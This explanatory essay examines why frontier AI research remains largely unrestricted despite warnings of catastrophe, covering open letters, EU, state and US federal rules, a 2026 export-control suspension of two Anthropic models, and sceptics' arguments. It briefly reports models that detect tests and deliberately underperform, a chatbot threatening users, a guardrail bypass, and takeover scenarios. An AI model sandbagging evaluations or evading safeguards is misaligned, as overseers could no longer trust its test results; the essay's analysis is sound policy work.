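# Why frontier AI research remains largely unrestricted despite catastrophic-risk concerns

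## The warnings, and what the law restricts

Frontier AI research increases the abilities of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of it. Many researchers and several heads of those companies have publicly said that it could end in catastrophe. Yet as of December 2026, few laws anywhere limit the research itself, so a company with enough money and chips is generally allowed to train as powerful a model as it can.

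People explain this gap in different ways. Some think the danger looks too distant or unproven to act on. Others say that restricted research would move elsewhere, that no developer can slow down while its rivals continue, that the benefits seem worth the risk, or that politics blocks action. Judging any of these explanations requires knowing what the warnings asked for and what the law already restricts.

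### Terms

Frontier research includes training runs, which are long computations in which software adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. A run often takes months on tens of thousands of chips. Engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations, and lawmakers use the same measure. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm ranging from mass death to human extinction. Someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own in ways its developers cannot stop. Legislators have set a lower threshold. California's 2025 law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

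A restriction on research is a binding rule that can forbid, cap or delay research or training, or require a license for it. A duty to publish a safety plan does not count, and neither does a rule about who may buy the finished model.

A rule can apply at three points. The first is research and training, where a government could cap the size of a training run or require a licence before it starts. The second is use inside the company. Developers use new models for their own code and experiments before customers get access, and may never sell them. The third is release, when a developer opens the model to customers or publishes its weights for anyone to download.

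The stage at which a law applies matters because the dangers arise at different stages. A rule on release can keep a model that helps with bioweapons away from the public, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights from the company's servers or a model from getting out of its developers' control during testing. People who worry mostly about loss of control therefore tend to want rules on training, which two of the three best-known public warnings called for.

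### Three public warnings

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No major laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one.

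Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. The statement called for no particular measure, which is probably part of why the company heads could sign it. They could still approve larger training runs without contradicting it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later described it, fairly, as a letter "acknowledging AI extinction risks".

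On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until most scientists agreed that developers would keep it safe and under control and the public strongly supported going ahead. The number of signers rose from more than 700 on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), to over 50,000 soon afterwards, according to CAIS, and near 65,000 in the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. So did people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence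 Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

The Future of Life Institute account also includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the company executives it names are Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the three who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The signers disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* (2025), described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text partly supports both readings. It would forbid development by default and let it resume once two conditions hold, so the burden of proof would fall on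 whoever wants to build. A legislator would have to specify who decides that the conditions hold and where ordinary frontier training becomes the development of superintelligence, because the text does neither.

No country has enacted such a prohibition. In 2026 some company heads also called for a slowdown, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas now drawing support from both American parties.

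### The law as of December 2026

Eight instruments bear most directly on frontier developers.

| Instrument | What it requires | Does it bind? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Duties began on 2 August 2025. | Yes. The European Commission can fine providers since 2 August 2026. | No express power. The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market. |
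| California: SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents. Staff who raise the alarm have legal protection. In effect since January 2026. | Yes, with civil penalties. | No. |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. | Yes, from January 2027. | No. |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Developers must have a safety framework, report incidents and, from 2028, undergo a yearly independent audit. | Yes. | No. |
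| China: generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of certain services to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. | Yes. | No published rule. Research with no public service is exempt. |
| UK | No statute on frontier models. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. | No. | No. |
| US federal: pre-release review, final in August 2026 | Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. | No. | No. |
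| US federal: White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. | No. | No. |

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws, but Article 2 exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market. The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear of a large training run before it ends, but the developer does not need a licence to continue. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

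Under the Act's preamble, purely internal use of an ordinary general-purpose model falls outside the rules, but models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. It is unclear how far this applies to a model that a company never sells in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025, whose signatories promise to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. That promise could require a developer to stop a training run, but each developer applies it to itself, using criteria it wrote.

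The three American state laws are similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups them under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds yearly independent compliance audits, according to *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at the firm Baker McKenzie. Connecticut has taken a narrower approach, with internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

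California's SB 53 requires more than transparency. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law covers the stage between training and release, though only through reporting. They also face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break a safety framework they have published. If a company's framework promised to halt training when a model showed some dangerous ability, California could penalise the company for continuing. The company could also rewrite the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

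China's binding rules apply to services. The 2023 measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, and they expressly exempt companies and institutes that research or develop it without doing so. The Chinese government would hardly need a published rule to halt a project it disliked, so the lack of one is weaker evidence that research is unrestricted there than it would be in a country where companies can sue the regulator. Britain has relied on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that spent weeks trying to break the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

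### Voluntary review in Washington

At the federal level, the United States has chosen explicitly voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models. Agencies build a classified set of tests for a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may let the government help choose those partners.

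The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because this list includes development, the order provides no basis for licensing either the training or the sale of models.

Much of this formalised what companies already did. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government's AI testing centre review new models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. (The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. It has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).) On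 the day of the order, OpenAI asked for more than the government wanted to impose, including mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder attributed this partly to real concern and partly to business interest, since compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies.

The contents of the finished framework are hard to determine. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official told reporters in August that it was final, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. The day before, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the President to release it, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards.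 The public can read the order that created the review, but as of 10 September it could not check what companies had agreed to.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company commits to monitor the "capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" and to ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor is to assess it independently. A board committee is to receive both sets of reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

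The Accord mentions training, which most of the binding laws barely touch. The signers promised to monitor their training runs but did not say when they would stop one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single method of testing; the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the document as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signers acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Several bills in Congress would do something similar, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that comprehensive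 federal legislation was still absent.

### The June 2026 suspension

Ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company. It is the most forceful action the US government has taken against a frontier model, and it was not based on any of the instruments in the table.

Anthropic offered two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was open to a limited set of users with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the company received a directive to cut off access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched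 both versions off for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Accounts of the reason differ. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, writes that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the models' guardrails that gave users unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this version. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, so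 outsiders had little evidence for checking either account.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells one company, in writing and in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited two authorities:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
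- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where goods may reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either ground would hold. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the mismatch between a regulation about military intelligence in named countries and an order covering every foreign national. The harder problem is whether using Fable involves an "export" at all, since a user types a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown lists three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry had relied. A bill to extend the rules to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that its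 sponsors thought the department did not yet have that power.

The department's best reply would probably be that access gradually hands over the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the export rules already let companies share finished software with foreigners on American soil, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

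The government dropped the restrictions within three weeks. On 26 June it let Mythos 5 go to certain trusted organisations and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic made commitments in return. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models.

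OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no one has reported that it received such a letter. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's complaint: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." After June, developers had more reason to agree to "voluntary" cooperation with Washington, since they had all seen how much the Commerce Department could do in an afternoon.

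Despite its force, the letter concerned access to two finished models. Anthropic's American staff remained free to train the next one. The order did affect research in one way, because foreign employees could not work with the company's best models for two weeks, which must have affected a laboratory with many such employees. But this was a side effect of how export law defines a foreign person. Anthropic's complaint also focused on access to models. In its statement, the company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe "deployments" through a fair statutory process, and does not discuss blocking training.

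### Whether "largely unrestricted" is fair

A compliance officer at a frontier developer could reasonably object to the phrase "largely unrestricted". By January 2027 such a company will answer to the European Commission and at least two American states, and later to Illinois auditors. It has promised the President outside audits. The Commerce Department once pulled a frontier developer's product on a few hours' notice. Under ordinary law, people can sue over harm, and prosecutors can charge anyone who uses AI to break into computers. These duties also shape research indirectly. A company that must explain its risk assessments to a regulator may run more tests, which takes time.

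The table supports much of this. It would be wrong to call frontier AI unregulated, and it becomes more wrong each year. None of these eight instruments was in force when the pause letter appeared in March 2023. Four of them are EU measures or US measures other than the federal government's voluntary ones, and all four are binding.

The last column shows, though, that none of the eight lets an official forbid a training run, cap its size or make it wait for a licence. The European code of practice and California's penalty for developers that break their own frameworks come closest, but in both the developer writes the condition. American controls on chip exports do limit what Chinese developers can train, but Washington adopted them to keep a lead, not because it thought the research too dangerous to do. "Largely unrestricted" is therefore accurate for research and training, but no longer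 for release, at least in the United States and Europe.

A developer that expects trouble at release has less reason to train a dangerous model, so the distinction may matter less for companies that depend on selling access. It matters more when a company can benefit from using the model internally, for example to speed up work on its successor.

### Explaining inaction and justifying it

Why governments have not restricted this research is a separate question from whether they were right not to. Suppose that legislators vote down a licensing bill because they believe the research would move to China. Their belief explains the vote even if it is false, but it can justify the vote only if it is true. Conversely, an excellent argument against licensing does not explain the vote if no legislator heard it.

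Explaining a decision takes different evidence from justifying it. An explanation depends on who could have acted, what they believed and who was pressing them, while a justification depends on how likely the catastrophe is, whether restricted research really moves elsewhere, and whether anyone could enforce a limit. The opening section of the June executive order includes the line "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". That is good evidence of the motive the administration wished to be known for, and fair evidence of its actual motive. It is no evidence that a licence for large training runs would stifle much innovation, or that the loss would outweigh the protection.

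The same caution applies to unflattering explanations. If company lobbying had killed every serious bill, that would show that governments had failed to weigh the question properly, but not that the bills were good.

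## The view that the danger is too distant or uncertain to justify restriction

Some lawmakers have opposed limits because they do not believe anyone has shown a danger that justifies them. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress opposed the state's SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both statements as examples of a wider movement that they criticise.

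Such statements are decent evidence of why the bill failed, though a politician can also cite a lack of evidence when the real reason is pressure from companies. Researchers make the most careful versions of the argument.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. They argue that both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, which takes much longer than inventing it, so their case doesn't depend on slow progress in the laboratory.

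Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts the danger for a different reason. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models are not the way to human-like intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that a month later he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". Fortune (2026) quotes him as advising people to ignore company heads who predict mass job losses because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

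That may be true of the company heads, but it hardly applies to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. LeCun also has interests of his own. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), now chairs a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The arguments have to be judged separately from the motives of the people making them.

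### No base rate and no agreed mechanism

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash from records of many similar drivers, but there is no comparable record of human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried to use animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution instead, but these aren't evidence of whether someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help much, because there are too few to show a trend and they involve today's technology.

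Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth, even though none has ended human civilisation, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no such model for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on existential risks and found a mixture of stories. In one, AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who run them. In another, it cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. The tournament's median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%.

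A forecaster's track record provides very little evidence of skill with rare events, so it is a poor basis for deciding whose estimates of them to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

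Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

This is a strong objection to any particular number, but a weaker reason to leave research alone, because a probability that nobody can measure is not necessarily small. The two researchers also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and there is no base rate for that either. They argue that restriction would concentrate AI in a few companies, create single points of failure and leave fewer people able to study the most capable models. But this is informal reasoning about an unprecedented future, much like the forecasters' reasoning. Their case ultimately rests on who bears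 the burden of proof, and someone who thinks that a company must also justify exposing the public to a possible catastrophe will put that burden elsewhere.

### Rules that fix on the wrong target

A government that accepted the danger might still not know what to restrict. In 2023 LeCun compared regulating AI at that point to hindering the early internet, according to Gizmodo. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he also warned that rules on research and development could strengthen the largest companies under the guise of safety.

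Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a rule has to define what it covers, and the definition can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it covers both a system that refuses claims and one that only reads the text on scanned forms. If a law makes the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every later use, the developer has to guard against uses it cannot foresee.

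Compute thresholds like those in European and Californian law show how this might happen to limits on training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now get much of their improvement after initial training, including by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A cap on training operations does not count that computing. If LeCun is right about language models, such a cap might also constrain the wrong kind of system while researchers develop the dangerous kind on less hardware. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and size, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

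The history of encryption is another reason for caution about early restrictions, because they targeted a technology that turned out to protect people. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a threat because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed a back door for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how the courts and the executive eventually undid these restrictions, and how encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

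The example has limited force, though, because the government could undo those restrictions. A mistaken rule can be reversible even if it does years of damage, but the case for acting early is about preventing harm that nobody can repair.

### What waiting buys

The remaining argument is that governments will know more later. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend) a "speculative" risk, meaning that it depends on assumptions that research could help to test. They also expect failures to show up while the stakes are low. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it rather than let it run a factory.

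Regulators often learn from failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. They would have struggled to design good curbs before anyone had seen such a crash.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". A government that waits may find that there is no danger and so avoid an unnecessary restriction. It has to weigh that benefit against the chance that the first clear warning will be the catastrophe itself, or will come too late for anyone to act.

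### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. They are not estimates, and the units are arbitrary.

- Restricting research now costs 10, whether or not the danger is real.
- Restricting it later, after a clear warning, costs 20, because more people depend on the technology by then.
- A catastrophe costs 1,000.
- The probability that unrestricted research would lead to catastrophe is 5%.
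- If the danger is real, the chance that the warning comes too late is 10%.

In a simple example, a restriction always works if the government imposes it in time, and there are no false alarms. Acting now causes a loss of 10. Waiting causes no loss in the 95% of cases where there is no danger. In the other 5%, there is a 90% chance of losing 20 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000, for an average loss of 118. The expected loss from waiting is 5% of 118, or 5.9.

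On these numbers, waiting is better, even though it ends in catastrophe one time in 200. Restricting now becomes better when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 8.5%, the break-even point at which that probability multiplied by 118 equals 10. The table shows how the break-even point moves if only the chance of a late warning changes.

| Chance that the warning comes too late | Probability of catastrophe above which restricting now is cheaper |
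|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

The cost of restricting later matters much less. Doubling it to 40 lowers the break-even point only from 8.5% to 7.4%. Doubling the cost of restricting now raises the break-even point to 17%, a slightly larger effect than doubling the chance of a late warning, which lowers it to 4.6%. But the chance of a late warning matters most, because nobody has measured it and it could plausibly be close to zero or well above half. Across its full range, the break-even point changes by a factor of fifty. Someone sure that warnings will come in time can accept a fairly high probability of catastrophe and still prefer to wait.

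If the catastrophe in the example costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 1%. If the cost is unlimited, as some people believe because extinction would prevent all future lives, any probability above zero justifies restriction. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God, and they reject making decisions this way.

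The assumption that restrictions work is just as open to challenge. If a restriction, early or late, would prevent only half of the catastrophes it targets, the break-even probability rises to about 15%. And if the two researchers are right that restriction makes catastrophe more likely, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify it.

### Why a warning might come late

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and sceptics can accept its description of the problem. Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

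Its most relevant findings concern the chance that a warning will come late. More models can now tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately performed worse when tested, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release. Good test results also do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Companies hold information that governments lack, and the models they use internally can be more capable than any that outsiders can examine. These findings weaken the assumption that evidence of danger will build up steadily, though they do not show that a warning would come too late.

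The British scholar David Collingridge described an older and more general version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change how it develops but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In the worked example, the Collingridge dilemma increases the harm done by restricting later, which was the number that affected the result least. This suggests that the dilemma is a fairly weak reason to act now. It becomes a strong one only if society comes to depend on AI so heavily that a government can no longer restrict it without unacceptable harm, because any warning would then be as useless as one that came too late. Collingridge himself advised favouring reversible decisions, which counts against both adopting rules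 that are hard to repeal and letting a technology spread until nobody can withdraw it.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Casper and colleagues, who work at MIT and the Quebec AI institute Mila, object to treating the existing evidence as neutral. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and engineers had discounted the warnings partly because of those earlier successes.

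Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The tobacco industry did so in the 1960s, and opponents of climate policy did so later. They criticize, among others, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers which argued that lawmakers should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to undo. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose.

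That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't show that the seventeen were wrong. The comparison with tobacco also has a weakness. By the mid-1960s, the industry was disputing doctors' strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody has evidence of that kind for extinction from AI. The comparison is more useful as a warning about who benefits from delay than as a reason to believe in the danger.

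Their most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (for instance, by forbidding a certain use), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (for instance, by making them report accidents). The three researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They defend compute thresholds on the same basis. If a threshold only triggers registration, a badly drawn one just makes some company do a little unnecessary paperwork.

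In February 2025 they credited the United States with fully adopting only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted several of the others, including incident reporting. So American legislators have accepted the case for acting under uncertainty, but only for measures that leave companies free to train what they like. This critique of the sceptics supports no more than that, since it gives no reason to cap training runs before the new rules have produced some evidence.

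### Measures that pay off either way

Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible, and many of these are also on the list of fifteen. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and more funding for research on risks.

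They would also strengthen what they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from any source. Hospitals, schools and power companies could get help to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers use AI to find them. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would hinder someone building a biological weapon whether or not AI had helped design it. These measures do not depend on any estimate of the danger, and they leave AI companies free to continue their research.

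Kapoor and Narayanan oppose only what they call extraordinary interventions. They identify three marks of these: the government acts on harm that it expects but has not seen, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 arguably had all three.

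One problem with resilience as an alternative to restriction is that governments have done little to build it, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. They blame the weakness of ordinary policymaking in the United States, and they warn that a government that neglects resilience may later have to take the drastic steps they oppose. If so, a legislator who rejects restriction because resilience is better should at least vote to fund resilience.

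The other problem is that resilience works better against some dangers than others. DNA screening and secure hospitals help against people who misuse AI, but it is much less clear that they would help against a system more capable than the people defending themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models that anyone can download, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still pursue these proposals, cautiously, because they do not expect such a system. Their policy therefore depends on a judgment about how likely the danger is, which is the original point of disagreement.

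### Doubting the timing and wanting rules anyway

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, shares much of LeCun's technical scepticism. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger will not produce general intelligence. Yet he signed the March 2023 pause letter, and two months later he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, much as new medicines do, and that a regulator should be able to recall them.

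In an essay from the same year, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus argued that a system does not have to be generally intelligent to do serious damage. In his view, a system's lack of intelligence is part of the problem if it is unreliable and companies connect it to enough important things, or criminals get hold of it. Similarly, a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

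LeCun and Marcus agree on roughly where the technology stands but disagree about what governments should do. They differ in how much harm they expect from AI that falls short of general intelligence, and in how much they fear that rules will entrench the largest companies. A legislator convinced that superintelligence is decades away still has to decide both questions. A long timeline can even be a reason to start early, if a workable inspection system would take years to build.

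## The view that restriction would move the research elsewhere

A legislator can believe that frontier research is dangerous and still vote against restricting it because they expect other people to do the same work elsewhere. If this displacement is complete, the country that restricts the research loses its benefits and remains exposed to the danger.

Better evidence of danger does not necessarily weaken this objection, because a government would hate to see a rival be the first to get a technology that could do catastrophic harm.

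### From a law review to the Speaker of the House

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made an early version of the argument in *Accelerating AI* (2010). Bill Joy, former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had wanted humanity to give up technologies that might produce uncontrollable machines. McGinnis replied that governments would not give up better computing because it is too useful to their armies. He argued that a country that restricted AI research would be "empowering the worst nations on earth", and that if the United States withdrew, rogue states would have more reason to develop the technology.

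A worldwide ban would avoid that problem, but McGinnis thought nobody could verify one. Building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities, while AI research "can be done in a garage", and many routes might lead to powerful AI. He doubted a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

The argument that AI research could be done in a garage is less convincing now for frontier research, which needs tens of thousands of chips. It still applies to some work on algorithms, which a small team can do cheaply.

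McGinnis still wanted the United States to use its lead to make AI safer. He proposed that the government fund "friendly AI", meaning systems that would not endanger people, with expert panels choosing the projects as they do in medical research. If those systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help guard against more dangerous ones.

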